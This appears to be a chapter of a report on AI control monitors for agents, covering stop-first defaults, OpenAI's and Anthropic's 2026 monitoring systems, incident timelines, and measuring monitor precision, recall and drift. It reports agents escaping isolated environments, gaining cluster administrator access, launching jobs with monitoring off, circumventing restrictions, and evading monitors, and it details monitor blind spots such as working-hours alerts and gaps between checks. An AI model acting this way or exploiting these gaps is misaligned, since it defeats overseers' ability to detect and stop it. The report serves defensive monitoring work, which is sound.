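A team that limits only the time to answer a page can meet its target while the agent continues for hours. If an action does its harm in two minutes, even a strict 30-minute limit is too long, so the monitor has to block the action before paging anyone.

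The plan also has to cover monitor failures. A crashed monitor raises no flags, so the monitor should send a regular signal, and a separate program should pause the work when the signal stops. OpenAI found several cases in which a monitored agent launched new jobs with monitoring turned off. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI intends to make each type of workload have its own safety case for monitoring, and to shut down automatically any workload that falls short of this rule. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

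People whose work the monitor stops need a quick way to appeal. They should see the flagged action and the reason for the stop. At level 2 in the table they could resume the session themselves, but at levels 3 and 4 somebody without a stake in the work should decide. The team should record every appeal and recheck some of the successful ones, since a person who wants to finish a job may resume a dangerous session.

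Somebody needs an emergency switch that stops all agents at once and does not depend on the systems they use. During the July incident, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and with that much control they might have been able to disable a switch located there. A separate switch should let somebody suspend the monitor's automatic actions if it starts blocking everything. Because this second switch could be misused to turn off the monitor's protections, agents must not be able to reach it, and the suspension should expire after a few hours unless somebody renews it.

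### Stopping or continuing by default

When the monitor flags an agent's work, the default determines what the agent does until a person makes a decision. The monitor can stop the work immediately and let a person restart it. It can let the work continue until a deadline, then stop it unless somebody has cleared the flag. Or it can page a person and let the work continue until that person intervenes.

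The cost rule from the previous section also applies to each hour of waiting. Suppose a real problem adds H hours of repair work for every hour the agent continues, and a wrong pause wastes K hours of work for every hour it lasts. If the flag is right with probability p and a person needs t hours to decide, the average costs are

stopping first: (1 − p) × K × t

continuing: p × H × t

The waiting time t appears in both, so stopping is better whenever p > K ÷ (K + H), however long the review takes. With K at 10 and H at 100, the monitor should stop the work if the flag has more than a 9% chance of being right.

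This holds only if the harm from a late stop and the loss from a pause both grow steadily. An agent can copy a customer database in a minute, and stopping it half an hour later prevents little of the harm, which favours stopping first. A large training run might lose little from a half-hour pause but a lot from sitting idle all weekend. The team can still stop such a run first if it also pays for somebody to be on call at weekends.

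Defaults differ most when nobody answers a page. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a 30-minute limit for the most serious alerts, after which staff are "expected to pause the activity" unless they have conclusively shown that the flag is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But a person still has to pause the run, and neither of OpenAI's August posts describes anything that would stop it if nobody answered, so in practice it would continue.

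Press accounts made the rule sound firmer. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* says staff are "required" to pause, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says the run simply stops. A team that wants the stricter version needs a timer that pauses the run at the deadline unless someone has recorded a reason to continue.

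### OpenAI's July monitor for long-running agents

OpenAI used a stop-first default for a model that can work alone for days. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model often looked for ways around restrictions that had made earlier models give up. This behaviour appeared during limited internal use, and OpenAI's existing tests had not captured it. The company paused access, developed new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor.

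The monitor reads the agent's trajectory, meaning everything the agent has done in the session so far. A check on single actions can miss a plan in which every step looks acceptable, and an agent that keeps trying can learn which actions the check allows. When the agent appears to be getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user. The user reviews the record and can resume the session if the flag is false.

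This default suits jobs that run for days, because they lose little from a short pause. Its weakness is that the person who decides whether to resume also wants the job finished. After ten false pauses, a user may resume the eleventh session without reading the record, much as Claude Code users came to approve nearly every prompt.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI describes all the actions they missed as low in severity.

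This test could show whether the safeguards recognise the kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about, but it is weak evidence about new kinds. It also cannot show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work, because OpenAI deliberately chose environments where failures had already occurred.

OpenAI did not publish the number of environments, the number of actions caught or missed, the false positive rate, or how often users resumed a paused session. The size of the set matters because a small one would leave the monitor's recall uncertain. If the replay produced ten misaligned actions and the monitor caught eight, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 44% to 97%.

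The replay was also inexact. OpenAI points out that the model might not attempt the same action again, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. The monitor cannot catch a failure that does not recur, so the team should count only the misaligned actions that occurred in the replay.

Severity ratings based on outcomes can make a dangerous miss look minor when luck prevented the harm. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have ended every process the agent had permission to end, but it timed out. For a gate, the team should rate what the action would have done if it had succeeded.

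OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access. It made the first version deliberately conservative, and says it has since tuned the system to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. The post gives no figures for this. A drop in interruptions could mean fewer false alarms, more missed problems, or both.

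### OpenAI's August system

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI already monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the incident occurred. The system it announced on August 18 covers more work and escalates in steps:

1. Activation classifiers inspect the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at every token it produces. A token is a word or part of a word.
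2. If a classifier finds something suspicious, automated investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system has surfaced the activity.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
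5. If those teams cannot show within 30 minutes of the page that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The activation classifiers would interrupt too many harmless sessions if they could stop work by themselves. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless token in a million, and its errors are independent, about 63% of sessions with a million harmless tokens would contain at least one false flag. The investigators therefore have a similar role to the second-stage filters in earlier sections and, like those filters, can discard real problems.

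Even if everyone meets the targets, the two 30-minute periods add up to an hour. The first period starts only when the system flags the activity, which may be some time after the activity begins.

The August rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the stronger Astra, they cover every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers (the computation a model does to produce its output), though the figure varies considerably between workloads. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for the monitoring and has not disclosed how much of its total compute it monitors. If monitored inference made up a quarter of the total, monitoring would add about 5% to total compute.

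### Targets compared with results

On September 20, a research model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been offline. The incident shows how the monitoring system performed under real conditions, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the times.

| Step | Target or rule in August | Result on September 20 |
|---|---|---|
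| From activity to alert | 30 minutes after the system surfaces it | Within 15 minutes |
| From alert to a person's response | No separate limit | 3 minutes |
| From alert to pause | 30 minutes for the most serious alerts, unless staff show the flag is false | About 2.5 hours, by hand |
| Automatic shutdown | A future goal for severe problems | Failed |

The monitor and the person on call were both fast, but if the alert had the highest priority, stopping the run took about five times as long as OpenAI's rule allows. Nearly three hours passed between the escape and the stop. The agent used its access to ask an outside chatbot for help with its task, which probably did little damage, but an agent stealing data would have had as much time.

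One case cannot establish OpenAI's usual response time, but it shows why a planted case should test the entire plan, including the shutdown, since this response would have passed a test that checked only whether the alert arrived.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI as saying its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The isolation failed, but monitoring detected the breach. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more adversarial testing. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

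OpenAI has also tested the monitor on the Hugging Face incident. In August it claimed that the current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke in. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in a later replay, the monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

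As Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out, this is the company's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent check. The test was also easier than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had used its investigation to improve the monitor's recall on the types of behaviour involved. A replay also doesn't test how staff would respond. Thirty hours is ample time for a responder who understands the alert, but staff had seen related behaviour weeks before the attack without recognising how serious it was.

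### Changes to OpenAI's system by November

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published the technical description it had promised, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. By then the system had four layers: activation classifiers, a language model that reviews recent activity, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation for sensitive workloads. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the most advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the activation classifiers and go straight to the reviewing model. That model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more.

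The August description of a check at every token therefore no longer fits some of the most important workloads. A single turn can last a long time without a check. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, which would cap this delay.

OpenAI sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag. Estimating recall requires such a sample, though the estimate leaves out anything the later layers also miss. OpenAI also separates investigators that look for incidents needing intervention from those that look for behaviour worth studying, which should help to avoid paging people at night about research findings.

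Human response is more limited than the 30-minute rule suggests. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), alerts outside the most advanced training reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned them off for internal Codex traffic. An alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. Auto-Review still blocks some Codex actions, but without an alert nobody learns that an agent may be trying other routes.

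The same article describes an outside test of the earlier system by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, between July 21 and August 11. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, and that some sessions could delay or avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these faults.

Coverage has continued to grow, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) reports that monitoring now includes all internal deployments that use tools. A model also needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use and from there to outside customers. These reviews depend partly on the monitor, so an error in measuring the monitor's recall can affect the decision to release a model.

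### Anthropic's blocking classifier

Anthropic chose a stricter default for its evaluations. After disclosing on July 30 that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, it paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. By August 31, Anthropic had deployed a classifier that watches for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If the classifier flags any of these, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

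Blocking the call prevents the immediate harm, and ending the task keeps the agent from looking for another way to do the same thing. Auto mode refuses the call but lets the agent continue. Ending the task makes sense for an evaluation, which the company may run thousands of times and can usually repeat. Employees would tolerate it much less if they lost a day's work each time.

Accurate flagging may be harder here than in ordinary work, because a security test requires the model to probe systems. The classifier has to distinguish probing the target from probing the test environment. In its guidance, Anthropic asks outside evaluators to tell their monitor which targets and actions are within the exercise, and to have it alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes beyond them.

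Wrong stops can also distort the evaluation by making the model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model would solve 40% of the tasks, and the classifier wrongly ends 5% of all attempts, whether or not they would have succeeded. If the evaluators count those attempts as failures, the model's score falls to 38%. Evaluators should therefore repeat these attempts or report them separately.

Anthropic built a separate version for reinforcement learning, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the monitoring. That incentive can arise because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Suppose a model cheats in 100 practice tasks, and the monitor ends the 80 in which the cheating is obvious. The other 20 still earn high scores, so training strengthens the less visible kind of cheating. Removing the 80 flagged tasks from the training data would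 avoid punishing the model for being caught, but training would still reinforce the cheating in the other 20. Anthropic does not explain how its modified version deals with this.

Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. Some high-risk environments were still paused, pending human review or an updated classifier. This is a form of staging by risk. Anthropic's announcement gives no precision, recall or false positive rate for either version of the classifier.

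### Acting before the evidence is complete

Both companies gave their monitors new powers within weeks. OpenAI announced its paging system 29 days after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic announced its classifiers 32 days after disclosing its own incidents. Neither account describes a long shadow phase, but the companies had months of experience with related monitors, and the incidents were not the only motive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had underscored their urgency.

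When the harm is severe and rare, there is a strong case for letting a monitor intervene before its recall is established. A shadow run would need to record 29 escapes, with none missed by the monitor, to support a recall above 90%. If a model escapes from its environment once a month, that would take more than two years, during which the monitor would not block escapes it could have stopped.

Wrong stops were also easier to tolerate because both companies had already paused much of the work, and the practical alternative to a monitor with unknown precision was to keep that work paused. A classifier that wrongly ended one evaluation in ten would still let the other nine finish. The monitors acted on internal training and tests, so their mistakes did not interrupt customers.

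But the same argument can lead a company to restart dangerous work too early. If the monitor is the reason for restarting, its recall matters far more than its false positive rate. A monitor that catches half of all escapes is a great improvement if the work would have continued anyway, but it is a poor reason to resume work that was safely paused. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* raises the specific concern that models of this class could evade monitors of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions.

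Unknown error rates also make it easier to weaken the monitor. Suppose it stops 500 sessions a week and only five of the stops are right. Staff will ask for a higher threshold, and they can cite 495 mistaken stops. Without a recall estimate, nobody can tell them how many real problems the monitor would then miss. In an Axios report quoted by The Next Web, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom said OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but he expected market pressure to partly determine how long it lasts and how strong it is.

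Once the monitor starts blocking, some of the missing evidence becomes harder to collect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that blocking safeguards limit what the company can learn about how models would act without them. If the monitor stops an agent that has just opened a password file, reviewers cannot see whether it would have used the password. They can replay the session in a simulated environment, but the agent may behave differently there.

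A working monitor may also reduce the pressure to fix the model. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, praised OpenAI for taking its long-running model offline but rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to get around their restrictions. This criticism applies more to a company that only adds a monitor than to OpenAI, whose response included further training of the model.

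Whether a monitor should act before it is proven depends on how fast and severe the harm is, how disruptive a wrong stop would be, and what would happen to the work without the monitor. If the work would continue anyway and one mistake could compromise another organisation's systems, a team should let an unproven monitor pause it. A wrong stop causes particularly little disruption in Anthropic's evaluations because they are easy to repeat. The case is weaker for a monitor that blocks customers' software releases, because a wrong block is very disruptive and reviewers can usually handle the flags while the team collects evidence. If the work is already paused, the team should leave it paused until there is at least some evidence of the monitor's recall.

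The team can gather some of that evidence in days rather than months by replaying known failures, having outsiders write new test cases, and planting a harmless case that has to trigger the real shutdown. After switching the monitor on, the team can label a random sample of unflagged sessions every week and check a sample of the monitor's stops. These checks provide much of the data a shadow phase would have collected. Anyone who wants to loosen the threshold should first have to rerun the planted cases.

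The monitor's early authority should also have an end date by which the team must produce the missing figures. If the team misses that date, the monitored work should pause and the monitor should keep its powers. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the interruptions could end them by delaying the measurements.

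## Model updates, drift and returning to an earlier phase

The evidence used to approve a monitor for its next phase covers one version of the monitor, used on one kind of work during one period. Some of that evidence goes out of date when the monitor, the work, the people or the definition of a problem changes. The team has to know which results each change affects, because if it had to repeat every test after every change, it would soon stop updating the monitor or stop testing it.

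### What each change leaves standing

| What changes | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to gather again |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's model or prompt | Labels, base rate, human baseline, time needed to undo a wrong stop | Precision, recall, severity ranking, delay, number of flags |
| The second-stage filter | First-stage results | Precision and recall of the two stages together |
| The monitored agent or its tools | Results for agents that have not changed | Base rate, recall, false positive rate and coverage for the new agent |
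| The users or their tasks | Recall on kinds of problem that have not changed | Base rate, false positive rate, reviewers' workload, cost of a wrong stop |
| The reviewers | The monitor's own accuracy | Accuracy and speed of reviewers and monitor together |
| The definition of a problem | Stored records, scores, coverage, delay | Labels the change could affect, then base rate, precision and recall |

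A new threshold takes the least work to retest, because the team can recalculate the results from the raw scores in its log, while a new model takes the most. Some changes are unannounced, such as a vendor's update to a model it hosts. To detect these, the team can rerun the monitor on a few hundred saved items every week and check whether more verdicts change than usual.

An update that puts the monitor and the agent on the same model creates a further complication. Anthropic tested whether a Claude model acting as a monitor would overlook misbehaviour by another copy of itself. It found no sign of this, but the samples were small, the scenarios were artificial, and another Claude model did most of the grading. A team in this position should rely on cases that people have labelled.

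When an agent changes, the old test cases may no longer resemble its failures. Anthropic trained a model to misbehave under certain plausible conditions. The company's alignment assessment missed the problem, and the model did not misbehave in the kind of work staff were giving their agents. Anthropic acknowledges that a new tool, or new software around the model, could trigger such behaviour. The monitoring did detect the misbehaviour in this case, but a team cannot count on monitoring to do so.

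A new agent can also be harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less monitorable than its predecessor's. If flags decrease after such an update, the agent may be misbehaving less or its misbehaviour may be less visible. To find out which, the team needs to test the monitor on new planted cases produced with the new agent and have people read some of the agent's unflagged sessions.

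Changes in user behavior can alter a monitor's error rates without any software update. As people get used to an agent, they may give it vaguer requests and more access. Auto mode's classifier was weakest at judging what a user had consented to, so vaguer requests would probably make a similar monitor less accurate.

If the team changes the definition of a problem, it can usually relabel old records instead of running the monitor again. When the new definition is narrower, reviewers only have to reread the items they had labelled as real problems, perhaps a hundred. If the definition is broadened, for example to include failed attempts, they may have to search thousands of items they had labelled as harmless for ones that now count as problems.

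### Running the new version beside the old one

When the team updates the monitor, the old version stays in its current role while the new one runs on the same live items and only logs its verdicts, as in the first shadow phase. New activity is a better test than the old test set, so the Toronto researchers ran a second silent trial after retraining their kidney model.

Reviewers can focus on the items where the two versions disagree. In this hypothetical week, the old version raises the 86 filtered flags from the earlier example and the new one raises 95.

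| Flagged by | Real problems | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Old version only | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| New version only | 9 | 26 | 35 |

The 60 shared flags count equally towards both versions' totals, so they do not affect the comparison. Reviewers label the other 61 in about ten hours and find that the new version catches five more real problems and raises four more false flags.

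One week is too short to establish that the new version is better. Of the 13 real problems that only one version caught, the new version caught nine. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time. After four weeks at the same rate, the split would be 36 to 16, and equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

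The labellers should not know which version raised a flag. They also still need a random sample of sessions that neither version flagged.

The comparison is less fair if the old version is already blocking sessions. Suppose the old version stops an agent at the fifth step, and the new version would have flagged it at the seventh, before any harm. The seventh step never happens, so the new version appears to have missed the problem. The team should count such cases as undecided, or replay them in a simulated environment.

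### Anthropic's comparison of two monitors

Anthropic's April report compares two versions of the monitor that reads both prompts and responses. The company first used a version that gave its verdict immediately, then switched to one that reasons in writing first. Both versions could read the agent's reasoning. The table gives the share of cases each version flagged. SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench are tests in which an agent pursues a hidden side task.

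| Cases | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena, agent without extended reasoning | 89% | 94% |
| SHADE-Arena, agent with extended reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 successful side tasks | 70% | 93% |
| Anthropic's own test set, after 400,000 harmless tokens | 77% | 87% |
| Real internal transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
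| MonitorBench, hard cases | 90% | 87% |
| The same, after 200,000 harmless tokens | 68% | 63% |
| The same, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The new version did better on most of the tests. On Minimal-LinuxBench it caught about 64 of the 69 cases instead of 48, a difference too large to be due to chance. The three declines are small, and one is a single transcript. The hard MonitorBench set has 20 cases, each run three times, so the drop from 90% to 87% is about two runs out of 60. Anthropic also used a very slightly different classifier for the MonitorBench results.

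Someone should still read the lost transcript to find out why the new version missed it, because those seven are the only problem cases in the table from real internal work. If the reason is general, such as more tolerance for accidents, the improvement on synthetic transcripts does not make up for the loss. A team could also wait until it has collected 20 or 30 real cases before retiring the old version.

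The rise in flags from 0.3% to 1% is harder to interpret. The old figure comes from early internal use of Mythos Preview and the new one from a later period, so the agents' work may have changed along with the monitor. Running both versions of the monitor on the same day's traffic would separate the two effects.

Suppose the monitor accounts for the whole rise. It would then raise 700 more flags in 100,000 exchanges, nearly all of them false. If those exchanges contain ten real problems and recall improves by ten percentage points, the monitor would catch one more problem. A second stage that drops 95% of the flags would leave 35 more to read, which would take about six hours at ten minutes each. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on catching one more problem if the problem is serious.

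However, this calculation assumes that the second stage works as well on the new flags as on the old ones, and Anthropic did not remeasure recall when it changed the filters. If first-stage recall rose from 70% to 93% while the share of flagged real problems that the second stage keeps fell from 80% to 60%, overall recall would stay at about 56%. A decision-maker could conclude that the first stage had probably improved, but would have no good evidence that more real problems were reaching the researchers.

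### Change plans agreed in advance

Medical device makers face the same choice between updating a model and keeping their evidence valid. In the United States, they generally have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has exempted changes that follow a plan the FDA has already authorised.

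FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for AI devices, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application.

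In the December 2024 edition, which the current one replaced, FDA advised makers to include in a plan only a few specific changes that they can test, and to fix the acceptance criteria beforehand. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use. Retraining on new data of the same type can qualify. If a changed model misses its criteria, releasing it anyway would deviate from the plan and probably require a new application. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too.

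A monitoring team can write a similar plan when the monitor passes a gate. The plan might allow a new version of the same model if it catches at least 28 of 30 planted cases of each type, loses no case at the highest severity level and raises at most 20% more flags. Letting the monitor take a new action, such as blocking releases when it could previously only pause sessions, would fall outside the plan and need its own gate.

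Many makers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. Under the December 2024 edition, if the older device had a change plan, they have to compare the new device with the version FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. Monitoring teams should likewise compare each update with both the version it replaces and the version that passed the gate. Otherwise, five updates that each lose two percentage points of recall could all meet a three-point limit per update but lose ten points in total.

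Under FDA's approach, an outside body approves the criteria and can act against a maker that ignores them. An internal plan lacks this safeguard, but a monitoring team can partly make up for that by having somebody outside the team approve the plan and any exceptions.

These rules may not suit devices built on generative AI. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate them. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such devices can change through their underlying model, prompts, guardrails or user interface. The FDA paper lists shadow deployment as one way to gather clinical evidence. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), makers may need to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their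 own, but the FDA paper sets no requirements.

### Evidence lost through blocking

Because blocking hides what an agent would have done, the team can no longer measure the monitor's accuracy as it did in the earlier phases. Medical AI has the same problem. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* that a model can affect the outcomes it predicts, and may then appear to lose accuracy while its performance is stable. For instance, if an alert leads to early treatment and the patient stays well, the alert looks like a false alarm.

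In the running example, 36 of the 86 filtered flags are correct, a precision of 42%. If reviewers can confirm only half of the correct flags because of blocking, precision appears to be 21%. A team that trusted this figure might reduce the monitor's authority even though it was working as well as before.

One remedy is to let a small random share of low-severity actions proceed. Suppose the monitor stops 400 low-severity actions a week and the team releases a random 5% of them. After ten weeks it has released 200. If 30 of those cause a real problem, precision for this kind of flag is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 21%.

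If each problem takes two hours to repair, the releases have caused 60 hours of work, but they also let the team apply the rule for automatic action. If a wrong stop wastes half an hour, automatic stopping is worthwhile only if precision is above 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 20%. Measured precision is 15%, so these flags should probably go back to reviewers, although the interval just includes 20%.

Randomly releasing flagged sessions is acceptable only if the possible harm is small and reversible. The harm should also fall on people who have agreed to the arrangement, and customers whose data might leak have not. Somebody should watch the released sessions and be able to stop them, and the team should end the releases if total damage reaches a preset limit. The team must also have real doubt about whether the flags are right, since otherwise the releases do harm without teaching it anything. The results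 apply only to low-severity flags, so precision at the severe levels remains unmeasured.

The team can also delay stopping the agent. An agent that has opened a password file could continue with its network access cut, and the monitor could end the session when the agent tries to use the password. The delay gives reviewers much better evidence of what the agent was doing. This is safe only if the isolation holds and the team knows which steps are irreversible.

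For severe flags, the team should stop the agent immediately and review the record later. Reviewers read the session up to the stop, without seeing the monitor's verdict, and judge what the next action would have done. The team can test these judgements by cutting the records of some completed sessions at a similar point and comparing the reviewers' predictions with what happened.

Planted cases can still measure recall after blocking starts, because the team knows the right answer in advance, but they don't measure precision on real activity. The team has to replace them regularly because developers tune the monitor on the ones it missed.

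### Statistical alarms

Accuracy can also decline slowly without any obvious change. Medicine offers only limited guidance on how to detect this. Andersen and colleagues screened 13,329 records and found 39 sources that specified a method for monitoring clinical AI. About a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported that anyone had tested or used the method in clinical practice. The one official guideline gave little advice on specific methods and seemed to assume that correct answers would be readily available. The review's searches ended in November 2023.

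One of the methods in the review is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. It adds up small shortfalls from week to week and raises an alarm when the total becomes too large. For precision, the weekly calculation is

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + target − slack − this week's precision)

The slack is a tolerance that keeps small chance variations from accumulating. Suppose the target is 42%, the slack is 5 percentage points, and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 10.

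| Week | Precision | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0 + 37 − 43 = −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 + 37 − 40 = −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 36% | 0 + 37 − 36 | 1 |
| 4 | 33% | 1 + 37 − 33 | 5 |
| 5 | 34% | 5 + 37 − 34 | 8 |
| 6 | 33% | 8 + 37 − 33 | 12, alarm |

Each of these results is within the 32% to 52% range that chance normally produces with 86 flags a week, but four low weeks in a row are unlikely to be due to chance. With these settings, the system would raise a false alarm about once every three years. If true precision fell to 32%, the alarm would sound after about three weeks on average. A rule that reacted to any single week below 32% would detect such a fall slightly sooner but would raise a false alarm about every seven months.

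To monitor recall, the team can update a similar sum after every planted case. Each miss adds 4 and each catch subtracts 1, the sum never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 12. If recall is 90%, a false alarm occurs about once in 350 cases. If recall has fallen to 70%, the alarm sounds after 19 cases on average. With ten planted cases a week, the team would get a false alarm about once every eight months and detect the drop in about two weeks.

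A precision alarm does not prove that the monitor has become worse. If the number of real problems falls from 50 a week to 25 and nothing else changes, 18 of 68 filtered flags are correct, and precision drops from 42% to 26%. Andersen and colleagues mention one correction, called lift, which divides precision by the base rate. It works well when nearly all flags are false, but here it would rise from about 840 to 1,060 although the monitor is the same. A better check in this case is

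(true flags ÷ false flags) ÷ (real problems ÷ harmless sessions)

This equals recall divided by the false positive rate and is about 1,440 in both weeks. The team still has to estimate the number of real problems from a sample, and any error in that estimate affects the result.

Other methods need no labels because they track changes in the monitor's input. One approach in the review is to count how many new cases fall into groups on which the model makes more errors. Anthropic's monitor missed more on MonitorBench when sessions were very long, so a team with a similar monitor could track the share of long sessions. Andersen and colleagues warn that the link between such changes and performance is highly unpredictable. If the input changes, the team should therefore label more cases rather than change the monitor's phase.

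### Triggers for moving back

As with the gates, the team should write down beforehand what will move a monitor to an earlier phase. If precision has fallen, the monitor is disrupting too much legitimate work, and reducing its authority solves this. The team should instead keep the automatic actions and add other protection if recall has fallen, because a monitor with less authority would no longer stop even the problems it still catches.

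| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Precision alarm, and new labels show that stops no longer meet the cost rule | Flags of this kind return to the advisory phase |
| One wrong stop causes serious damage | That action returns to the advisory phase until somebody has investigated |
| Recall alarm on planted cases | Automatic actions continue, people read more unflagged sessions, and agents lose access to the most sensitive systems |
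| Reviewers leave flags unread for two weeks, or repeatedly accept wrong ones | The team raises the threshold or returns these flags to the shadow phase |
| The monitor's model changes without a side-by-side run | The old version resumes, and the new one starts in the shadow phase |
| The monitor reads less than 95% of the work it should cover | Unread work pauses or goes to human reviewers |

These numbers are examples, and each team has to choose its own. If a company allows certain work only because the monitor covers it, a recall alarm should pause that work until the team has found the cause.

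Each trigger should take effect automatically unless a named person records a reason for an exception, and exceptions should expire after a few days. Moving back also requires reviewers. If a monitor that blocks 86 actions a week returns to the advisory phase, somebody needs 14 hours a week to read its flags, and the team should reserve that time in advance. The team should also keep the previous version working, because a vendor may have withdrawn the old model by the time they need it.

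A monitor that has been moved back to an earlier phase should have to meet the evidence requirements for the later phase again, on new data, before it returns. A few good weeks are not enough, because teams investigate after unusually bad results, and the next results will often look better by chance even if nobody has fixed anything.
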